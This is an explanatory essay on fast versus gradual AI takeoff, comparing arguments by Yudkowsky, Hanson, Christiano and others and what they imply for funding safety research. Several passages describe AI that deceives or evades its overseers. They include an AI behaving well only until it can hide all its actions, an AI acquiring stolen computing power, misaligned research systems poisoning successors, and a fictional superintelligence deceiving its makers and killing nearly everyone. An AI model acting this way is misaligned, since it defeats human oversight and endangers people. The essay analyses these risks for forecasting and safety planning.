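# Fast or gradual AI takeoff, and whether a diversified research portfolio can hedge between them

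## What takeoff speed means, and the decision it bears on

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who study advanced AI disagree about how long it would last. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and its most sudden and local form is informally called "foom". A gradual takeoff takes years or longer and has large, visible effects before it ends. Many authors call a gradual takeoff "slow", which has caused a lot of confusion.

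The disagreement matters to anyone who has to fund safety research now. A funder with ten million dollars for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, might have to choose between two applicants. The first wants to work out in advance, largely on paper, how a system could keep its intended goals while it redesigns itself over a few weeks. The second wants to study how each year's AI products fail and apply the fixes to the next year's. If takeoff lasts six weeks, the second applicant won't have another year's products to learn from when the lessons matter most. If it lasts fifteen years, the first applicant's method may turn out to fit a kind of system that nobody built. In a note for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this problem the nearsightedness of early safety work. Nobody yet knows what form the eventual AI will take, and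 a takeoff over years would give later researchers a much better view of it. The funder has to divide the money without that view and without knowing how fast takeoff will be.

### How AI could improve AI

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work that makes AI systems better, such as devising algorithms, writing code, running experiments and designing chips. Automating this work means having AI systems do it instead of people, in small parts at first and perhaps eventually entirely. A loop can then form in which better AI does more of the research and speeds it up, so that still better AI arrives sooner. The loop can also run through investment and hardware. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe how an AI that automates more tasks has more economic impact and so attracts more investment in AI. Such an AI also speeds up hardware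 research, which makes computing power cheaper for its successors.

The strength of the loop depends on how much of the work the AI does. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates this with an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement 0.05% faster, which is a feedback loop too weak to notice. If Google's products did nearly all of its staff's work, a 10% improvement in all of them would make the staff almost 10% more productive. Bostrom uses the word "crossover" for the point at which a system's own actions become the main driver of its further improvement.

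Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that growing automation of AI research might only keep progress at its present pace, so a working loop need not mean acceleration. People who expect a gradual takeoff can still accept the loop. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasts, explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that they think the loop gets going only once machines have also taken over the physical side of AI, such as making the hardware, so they expect it to take longer. On the fast view she also describes, automating software research is enough, and the loop needs only months.

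### Four meanings of "speed"

People who argue about takeoff speed may mean clock time, continuity, locality or the date advanced AI arrives. One of these can vary without the others.

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from the first human-level machine to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A three-week takeoff fits none of these categories. A four-month takeoff is moderate by his definition but fast by any definition that counts months as fast.

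The larger problem is that definitions of takeoff start and end at different points. Cotton-Barratt and Ord start near human level and suggest ending either when AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or when it does almost all economically productive work. Those two endpoints could be years apart. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, starts much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value in 2020), and ends at 100%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expects that stretch to take about three years and significantly superhuman AI to follow within another year. The same forecast therefore gives a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's definition and perhaps less than one by Bostrom's, which starts roughly where Davidson's ends.

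A takeoff curve is continuous if ability climbs through every intermediate level rather than jumping over some. A continuous curve can still be very steep. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only a little higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. For this reason, *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". These terms would help, but they don't specify what the curve measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, raises this problem in a written exchange on the subject, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). By his account, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, broke the trend in Go performance even though it contained only a small amount of new technology, so the curve was smooth for its components but not for its results.

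Locality is about where the acceleration happens. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) opens by contrasting a breakthrough inside a small group with an acceleration spread across many actors. The RAND report separates takeoff from diffusion, the rate at which the economy adopts abilities that AI already has. AI might advance quickly inside one laboratory while shops, hospitals and ministries carry on much as before, and outsiders would see little until the laboratory released something. Conversely, modest improvements would transform the economy without a great leap in ability if everybody adopted them at once.

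The arrival date is called the timeline. For example, Sarma and colleagues report that experts in a large survey gave 2047 as their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, which leaves open what would happen afterward. A commenter on *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* notes that one person can consistently expect foom next week, and another can consistently expect a gradual takeoff between 2150 and 2200. It is equally consistent to expect a gradual takeoff that starts next week, or foom in 2150.

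### Christiano's output test

According to AI Impacts, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The four-year period must end before the single year begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles falls within some four-year period in which it at least doubles.

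The test is attractive because statisticians could apply it without first agreeing on what counts as human-level. But it does not measure clock time, as a hypothetical trajectory shows. The basic model comes from a reply, evidently by Christiano, under the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. In this model, world output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and AI output triples every year. The example here also assumes that people's output grows by 3% a year and that AI output catches up with it in year 4. The rounded figures follow.

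| Year | People's output | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

World output grows by a factor of 2.2 from year 0 to year 4 and doubles within a single year only after that, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. The same figures would also fit a case in which narrower systems produced all of the AI output up to year 4, the first AI with human-level ability across nearly all tasks appeared at that point, and its successors were far beyond human ability five months later. Measured by the calendar, that takeoff would have lasted five months.

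The verdict is also sensitive to small changes. If people's output stays flat, growth over the four years drops to a factor of 1.98, just short of a doubling, and almost the same history counts as fast. Christiano seems to have recognized this. In the same reply, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff by his own test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, and added that nearly all of that probability was in worlds close to the boundary.

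The mismatch can also run the other way, which is the main point of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. If AI output grows tenfold every year instead of threefold, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces only about an eighth as much as people do. World output has grown by about a quarter in the four years before that. The takeoff is fast by the output test, even though AI may have improved at a steady rate for a decade.

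Yudkowsky objects instead to the picture of growth rates climbing into the thousands of per cent, which he says in Yudkowsky and Christiano is not part of his view. He expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, partly because regulation and reluctance would keep earlier systems from spreading widely enough to affect output. He readily agrees that no four-year doubling will come first.

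Cotra would rather measure how fast physical technology advances once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make in each calendar year. On the fast view in Planned Obsolescence, these fields change little while the software improves, then make centuries of progress within months or less. On the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. "Slow" in this debate rarely means several decades in which to adapt, and people who expect that are closer to those Cotra describes as expecting no takeoff at all.

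### Bets, hedges and correlation

A bet is a line of research that pays off only or mainly if some uncertain assumption is true. Of the funder's two proposed projects, the paper method is a bet on a fast takeoff, and the yearly study of failures is a bet on a gradual one. All the bets a funder holds at one time make up a portfolio. A hedge is a bet that pays off in the cases where another bet fails, and in this sense the two projects hedge each other. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the word this way when they recommend research aimed at fast takeoff as a hedge against a scenario they would rather avoid. They add that some choices of strategy could change how likely a fast takeoff is. They therefore think it is a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when setting strategy, although a researcher may reasonably assume one for technical work.

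Correlation is the degree to which two answers, or the successes of two bets, tend to occur together. Suppose each of two bets has an even chance of succeeding. If they are independent, both fail one time in four. If they always succeed or fail together, both fail half the time, and the second bet adds no protection. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, they never both fail. Bets on a fast and on a gradual takeoff come close to this last case by definition, which makes the takeoff question on its own look easy to hedge.

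Besides takeoff speed, a funder is uncertain about when human-level AI will arrive and whether larger versions of present systems will reach it without some new idea. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into types that combine answers to all three questions. Experts who expect present methods to suffice, with incremental improvements, also expect an early arrival and a takeoff shortened by automated research, whereas those who think somewhat more innovation is needed expect a later arrival and a gradual takeoff. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the types are idealised, and people may hold these views together for reasons unrelated to how AI will develop. But if the answers are linked in reality, even roughly, several projects in a portfolio that looks varied could depend on the same assumption.

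One proposal for acting under this uncertainty is to spread bets across the possible answers to the open questions instead of settling them first, which works so long as the questions are not strongly correlated. Takeoff speed and timeline are an awkward first pair to test this on, because people disagree even about the direction of the correlation. Cotra thinks that a slower takeoff would probably come later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI (artificial general intelligence, with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks) comes soon. If Cotra is right, a funder who backs only research for a gradual takeoff is also betting, perhaps unintentionally, on a late one.

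## The case for a fast takeoff

The argument for a fast takeoff goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on early computer designs with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected that machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them.

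Good's premises do not imply an explosion, because they leave open how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to build. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If each machine is instead 50% better than the last but takes ten years to build, the takeoff is gradual.

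### Yudkowsky's self-improving system

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to define the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much problem-solving ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He illustrates it with a nuclear reactor. Each neutron in a pile of uranium leads, on average, to k new neutrons, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

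Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, but the example separates two factors that Good treated as one. The pace depends on both the return from each round and how long a round takes. For AI, the length of a round is the generation time, which is how long an AI system takes to help build its successor. A return below 1 gives what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. A return slightly above 1 gives "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. He expects a return well above 1 and very short rounds.

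In the scenario Yudkowsky regards as typical, a project at a company, university, hedge fund or government develops an AI until its improvements to itself no longer level off. The AI rewrites its own software and rents or steals more computing power, neither of which requires building a chip factory. He leaves open whether getting from there to superintelligence takes seconds or years. Eventually the AI can design molecular machinery that builds still better hardware, and people can no longer compete with it. He suggested solving protein folding as one route to such machinery. Narrow programs have since become very good at predicting protein structures without leading to it, although he did not tie his argument to that route.

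His main evidence for a high return is human evolution. He reads the fossil record as showing that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains apparently did not become drastically harder to improve as they got better. Evolution worked throughout by random mutation and selection, without foresight, whereas an AI would use each gain in ability to look for the next one.

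Yudkowsky had already made this argument in 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson that makes up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Natural selection changes genes, he wrote, but genes have only rarely changed how natural selection works. People improve their tools and sciences, but with much the same brains as the first farmers had. Progress has accelerated anyway. An AI that could redesign itself completely would also improve its ability to make further improvements, and Yudkowsky expects this to cause much sharper acceleration. He concludes that a self-improving system will either get stuck at a low level or improve very rapidly, with only a narrow range of conditions in between that would produce slow, steady progress.

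He also thinks Good set the starting point for an intelligence explosion too high. Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it can't write a computer science paper. An AI might therefore set off an explosion while it is still worse than people at many things, if it is good enough at designing AI.

The evolutionary evidence suggests a fast takeoff but falls well short of establishing one. Yudkowsky grants that evolution and engineers may find different things hard, but replies that it would be a strange coincidence if improving intelligence became sharply harder just past human level. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects progress to stall there. It is a weaker answer to someone who expects useful ideas to get steadily harder to find, since that requires no coincidence.

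Hanson objected that history doesn't fit the theory either. If changes to the process that makes improvements matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with innovations such as culture, writing and scientific thinking. Hanson argued that the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised growth rates by a similar factor, and he doubted that writing caused farming or that scientific thinking caused industry. He added that an AI able to change its own design might still lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

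### Would the gains stay inside one project?

Hanson accepts that tools can help improve one another. He mainly doubts that a single group could keep the benefits to itself long enough to overtake everyone else. To test the idea, he imagined UberTool, a company that privately improves its own tools, uses those to build still better ones, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries.

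Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He was unusually right about where the technology was going, but the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argues that the tools fell short because effective tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

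Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors can copy one another, buy from one another or share standards. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival. Farming and industry produced far less lopsided results, and Hanson thinks this was mainly because information leaked more easily. If AI is like farming and industry in this respect, many firms would share each improvement and the whole economy would speed up. As Yudkowsky understood this picture, many specialised AIs would trade knowledge and skills, and no single AI could do everything a person can.

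Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not improve his team's brains, which were the most important part of the process. He also argued that AI improvements would be hard to trade. The AI programs of 2008 differed so much that a change to one program's code was of little use to another, and a new program could learn from raw data more easily than it could import what an old one had learned. He added that even if programs were similar, high enough returns would turn a small lead into a large one before anybody could copy it. In his example, the nearest rival is seven days behind, but the leader advances so far in those seven days that it can then shut the rival down.

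He compares two cases of catching up. China's economy grows faster than Australia's because China can import knowledge that already exists. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans because humans' genetic improvements could not spread to them. The dispute is largely about which case AI projects would resemble. Yudkowsky has moved a little toward Hanson. He noticed that chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code openly, and came to regard Hanson's picture as "not completely unthinkable", though he still leans toward a local explosion.

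Speed matters less to Yudkowsky's position than its reputation suggests. He is the best-known defender of foom, but he was prepared to accept a takeoff that many people would not call sudden, so long as one project stayed ahead. In the 2008 debate, he wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

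### Automated research without a self-rewriting program

The modern case for a fast takeoff requires AI systems that can do the jobs of the people who now build AI, but not a program that understands and rewrites itself. Its fullest statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate this work. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that packs years of advances into months or less.

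They concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, with computing hardware roughly fixed. Software can improve faster than hardware because a company can use an improved system to work on the next improvement almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of construction and manufacturing. They also argue that AI research might be automated before most other work because it happens mainly on computers, it has many clear measures of success, AI companies know their own working methods better than anyone else's, and a company that automates it gains a large advantage over competitors.

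The mechanism has two parts. First, AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they become better and faster at research. A company can't copy its best scientist, but it can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel, as the AI governance research organisation GovAI points out in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, its summary of the paper.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. They start with tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running its models to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the number of researchers:

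10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or about 20 million.

They allow for the number of tokens per working day to be ten times higher or lower, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

That range leaves out some important uncertainty. It is based on the assumption that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. If it cost a hundred times as much per token, the central figure would fall from 20 million to 200,000. The estimate also uses all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers. A company that gave a tenth of it to research, at the hundredfold cost, would have the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, which is still a large increase but not an overwhelming one. The claim that automation would add many researchers is therefore fairly robust, but whether it would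 add millions depends on the running cost.

More researchers also need not mean proportionally faster progress. Chan and colleagues support the idea of a large speedup by suggesting that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers. A laboratory that lost nine tenths of its staff would have to drop some of its best projects, while one that grew tenfold might put the new staff on projects it had already judged less promising.

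Yudkowsky thought that running more minds was the least valuable use of computing power, and that making minds larger, faster or better designed would do more, because ten chimpanzees can't replace one human scientist. Chan and colleagues accept a version of this, writing that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to substitute for one genius. If so, counting workers understates what a more capable generation of AI would add.

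In the second part of the mechanism, the enlarged workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Some improvements reduce the computation needed to run a system of a given ability, so the company can run more copies on the same chips. Others make training more efficient, so the company can train a more capable system with the same chips. The loop is weak while people do most of the work and strengthens as AI takes over more of it, as in the example of Google's search engine.

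Chan and colleagues say that, under full automation, even the present pace of efficiency improvements would enlarge the workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. At those rates, a hundredfold reduction takes from about eight months to just over two years. Some of the fall in price came from better hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer to achieve the same reduction.

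The authors name four kinds of friction that could slow the loop or stop it:

- Useful ideas may become harder to find, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work.
- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data.
- Some tasks may be hard to automate.
- Some processes, such as long training runs, take time however many researchers there are.

They judge the evidence on these to be preliminary and mixed, but consistent with an explosion. Their illustrative calculation uses published estimates of the returns to research and assumes that nothing else slows progress. Under those assumptions, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, enough that a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

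### *AI 2027* as a picture of such a takeoff

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional takeoff of this kind, almost month by month, in *AI 2027*. An American company, OpenBrain, decides to use its AI systems for AI research before anything else. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of a system that programs better than any person. These are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed, but OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because experiments and judgement limit the work. The next system is better than any person at AI research as a whole, and the company's staff increasingly watch work they can't follow. By the end of the year OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

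OpenBrain's leaders find signs that their AI is deceiving them, but they are reluctant to stop because a Chinese rival that has stolen one of the earlier systems is a few months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can oversee them.

A scenario this detailed is bound to be wrong in places, and its vividness is not evidence that it is likely. It is useful because it shows how the steps could fit together without any single dramatic invention. In the scenario, programming speeds up first, then research, and each new system comes from a process like today's but with fewer and fewer people involved.

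### What the modern case changes

Recent arguments for a fast takeoff mostly no longer involve a sudden jump. Yudkowsky allowed for a takeoff lasting seconds, whereas in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress accelerates over more than a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI-accelerated research driving a century of technological progress in a few years. These speeds would still alarm a government or a safety researcher, but researchers would have intermediate systems to study, at least briefly.

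The modern case also no longer needs a lone project, since several companies could automate their research at about the same time. Hanson has so far been closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about the sharing of improvements. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, openly available models are only four months behind the best closed ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that improvements stay inside the system that made them. But a company with millions of automated researchers could produce thousands of small insights in-house, which partly answers Hanson's point about Engelbart. It would still lack the large community of outside users that Hanson thought effective tools depend on.

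The modern case still includes Yudkowsky's claim that acceleration magnifies a lead. Suppose a rival stays four months behind while the leading company's progress rises to ten times today's pace. Those four months would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. The rival would fall further behind in ability even if it copied as quickly as it does now.

Two funders who both expect a fast takeoff could therefore have good reasons to back different projects. Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that could prove that each change to itself was safe, which is close to the paper method that the funder's first applicant proposed. Chan and colleagues worry instead that misaligned AI systems doing research could "poison" the development of their successors while people lose the opportunity and expertise to notice. A funder persuaded by them might support better ways of overseeing automated research, and could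 start testing these on the systems that companies use today.

The case depends on three premises. The first is that AI development becomes fully or almost fully automated. If people still do a tenth of the work on each new system at their old speed, and everything else has to wait for them, progress can be at most ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. The second is that returns to research are high enough for a growing workforce to find improvements faster than they get harder to find. The third is that no other bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments or the months that a large training run takes, limits progress instead. The premises don't have to hold forever, since physical limits will eventually end any explosion, but all three have to hold at the same time until AI is far beyond human ability.

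If each of the three premises has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance of a fast takeoff by this route is only 34%. But they probably aren't independent. AI good enough to do every part of the research might also find ways to learn more from small experiments, which would ease the shortage of computing power. If the three premises always held or failed together, the chance would be 70%.

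## The case for a gradual takeoff

Some people who expect a gradual takeoff think that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of ability, and that systems well short of superintelligence will already change the world a great deal. Others think the world will absorb AI slowly, however quickly the technology improves. Someone can accept one claim without the other, as Yudkowsky does in expecting slow adoption but a sudden takeoff.

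### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as a return to some of Hanson's old arguments with new ones added. Christiano reasons that worse versions of a thing are easier to build, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one. He argues that the slightly worse AI would bring economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that AI had already transformed.

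Christiano expects investors to fund weaker but profitable AI systems before much more powerful ones are built. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would have bought an AI that could transform the economy, and its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months, so somebody should already have built it. He applies similar reasoning to design. If some general ability makes AI far more useful, developers will accept lower speed and higher costs to get it early, so it should first appear in a weak and expensive form.

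Christiano concludes that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because the date of superintelligence isn't fixed. For example, a fast takeoff could produce superintelligence in 2040 after a decade of minor effects, while a gradual one could produce it in 2050 after eight years of upheaval. That upheaval would start in 2042, two years after the fast takeoff would have produced superintelligence. Christiano's claim is true relative to the arrival of superintelligence, which is what matters for whether researchers get intermediate systems to study, but it doesn't imply that those systems will arrive at an earlier date.

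In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano added an argument about pace that doesn't depend on investors. People improve AI at a certain rate, and AI can also improve AI, at first much more slowly. AI takes over the work when its rate catches up with the human rate. So if AI had been doubling in output every year until then, it would be strange for the next doubling to take ten seconds. Christiano sketched a series of one-year doublings, followed, once AI had taken over the work, by a doubling in six months, another in three months, and so on.

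That series is less gradual than it sounds, because six months plus three plus one and a half, continued forever, adds up to only twelve months. No physical process could fit infinitely many doublings into a year, but the first seven would multiply AI output by 128 in just under that time. Most of the time to prepare comes before AI takes over the research. Christiano gave this schedule for the case where AI can fully replace human researchers. He thought it more likely that people and AI together would outpace AI alone, which would make the acceleration start earlier and last longer.

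### Chimpanzees, elephants and dinosaurs

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human species. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain, yet they have less than a tenth of the effect that humans have on their surroundings. He thinks inventions and companies often work the same way, with a nearly complete precursor being almost useless. For example, he can't think of a cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

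Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that the ability to do science was a side effect. Features that nobody is optimising can change abruptly, whereas AI developers will be optimising for usefulness throughout. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would therefore look nothing like a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky grants that this could change the shape of the curve. But he argues that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to make metallurgy, nuclear physics and everything else possible. Changes like that are possible whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers might come across one.

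*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* presents the dispute as a thought experiment about whether animals selected directly for building a civilisation would have got there much more smoothly than humans did. Simple changes that would have helped chimpanzees accumulate culture probably did exist, so the discussion there narrows the issue to whether people looking for such changes would miss them. A company that tests its systems on useful work every week seems likely to notice a partial success and build on it. Christiano's answer is strong in that case, but weaker if a partial version of the crucial ability has no effect that a customer or researcher would notice.

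Christiano suspects that humans differ from chimpanzees mostly in brain size, and that this difference continues a trend of accelerating brain growth also seen in birds and other primates. Yudkowsky answered that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains with a smaller share of their energy. If size were enough, one of them should have evolved human-level intelligence before us. He infers that the brain's design had to improve before extra size became worthwhile.

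Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the conversation, pointed out that this was evidence that brain design improved somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not that a major innovation occurred between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his argument didn't depend on such an innovation. This weakens the chimpanzee example considerably. If brain design improved gradually over tens of millions of years and scaling then produced the remaining gains, the underlying process was fairly continuous, even though its effects on the world were not.

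The effects are still a problem for Christiano's view. *Homo erectus* was a slightly worse human, as Yudkowsky says, and it lived for well over a million years without building a city. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers another explanation, that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and the sharing of innovations across a group. If so, the human example is poor evidence about what one smarter machine could do by itself. AI systems trained on human writing already start with much of that shared culture.

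### Thresholds

Yudkowsky also argues that a small improvement can cross a threshold beyond which everything changes, as in his reactor example. A reactor that couldn't quite sustain a chain reaction did exist about an hour before the first one that could, but it produced far less power.

Thresholds can also come from an AI's incentives. Suppose an AI would act against its operators if it could hide everything it did. A version that can hide only 95% of its actions expects to be caught, so it doesn't act against them, and they see a well-behaved system. The next version can hide everything, so it acts. The AI's ability to hide its actions has risen smoothly, but nobody has seen a smaller failure first. The funder's second applicant wants to learn from each year's failures, but even a takeoff with many intermediate systems might not produce the ones she most needs to study.

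Christiano accepts that thresholds exist, and asks how much time separates the systems on either side. An AI that could improve itself to superintelligence in two hours without human help would surely come after one that would need two years. Yudkowsky agrees, but he and Christiano disagree about how long after. Christiano's rough guess is that the time required halves each year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the faster system would arrive about 13 years after the slower one, long after the slower one had reached superintelligence. For the faster system to arrive before then, the time required would have to halve at least every eight weeks or so.

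Yudkowsky doesn't expect a smooth curve here. He thinks most AI systems would never reach superintelligence, however long they ran, because they lack something essential. Once a system has it, the time required to reach superintelligence could be short from the start. In Cotra's summary, Yudkowsky and Christiano both think this time drops at some point from infinity to a finite number, but Yudkowsky expects that number to be fairly small, while Christiano expects it to be large and then to decline. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement.

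Yudkowsky and Christiano don't necessarily disagree much about how long takeoff will last. Christiano expects it to take roughly a couple of years, and Yudkowsky considers that possible.

### Go, aircraft and the atomic bomb

AlphaGo was a test of how often AI makes sudden leaps. Christiano first estimated that its successor, AlphaZero, was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend in Go programs. After working through the ratings again, he settled on about ten, which he admitted was a lot more. But he thought the leap was large because hardly anybody had invested in computer Go before DeepMind put a large, well-equipped team on it. Large gains should be expected on neglected problems, but by the time AI is close to transforming the world, he expects investment in the trillions of dollars and few easy gains left.

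Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from the edge of a large field. The Wright brothers built their aircraft while other people were spending far more on other ways to travel. An industry could spend a trillion dollars on AI, and the decisive prototype could still come from a direction few of its researchers were exploring.

Christiano considers nuclear weapons the most abrupt case that could plausibly resemble AI. Yet the Manhattan Project took years and, by his estimate, cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Yudkowsky replied that he expects AI to differ from nuclear weapons too, and that he would be much less worried if it resembled them.

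AI has since developed more as Christiano described. Several companies are scaling up similar language models, and open models follow the best closed ones so closely that the leading companies are unlikely to be relying much on a secret method. But Yudkowsky had said that AI might develop this way, and that he would still expect abrupt and fatal behaviour at the end.

Yudkowsky's view is generally hard to test. Christiano complained that it predicts crazy events at the end and nothing unusual before. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. The steady stream of better programming assistants since then supports Christiano's forecast but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's. They did find one prediction to disagree about in advance. Christiano thought it very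 likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before an AI catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve. However, Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only after the catastrophe.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts tried to estimate a base rate for discontinuities instead of trading examples. Its researchers count an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above what they would expect from past progress. They express its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2007, for instance, chess programs jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress.

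Technological discontinuities equivalent to more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate appeared to be rare. AI Impacts had not finished its investigation, but it had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. It called the base rate "extremely low" and found no convincing reason to expect a higher one for AGI, although it considered the question open.

This supports Christiano's presumption that the next technology will improve without a large jump. How strongly it does depends on how many technologies and measures the researchers searched to find those five, and on how they chose to extend each trend. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about Christiano's analysis of Go, since someone looking back for a smooth measure may well find one.

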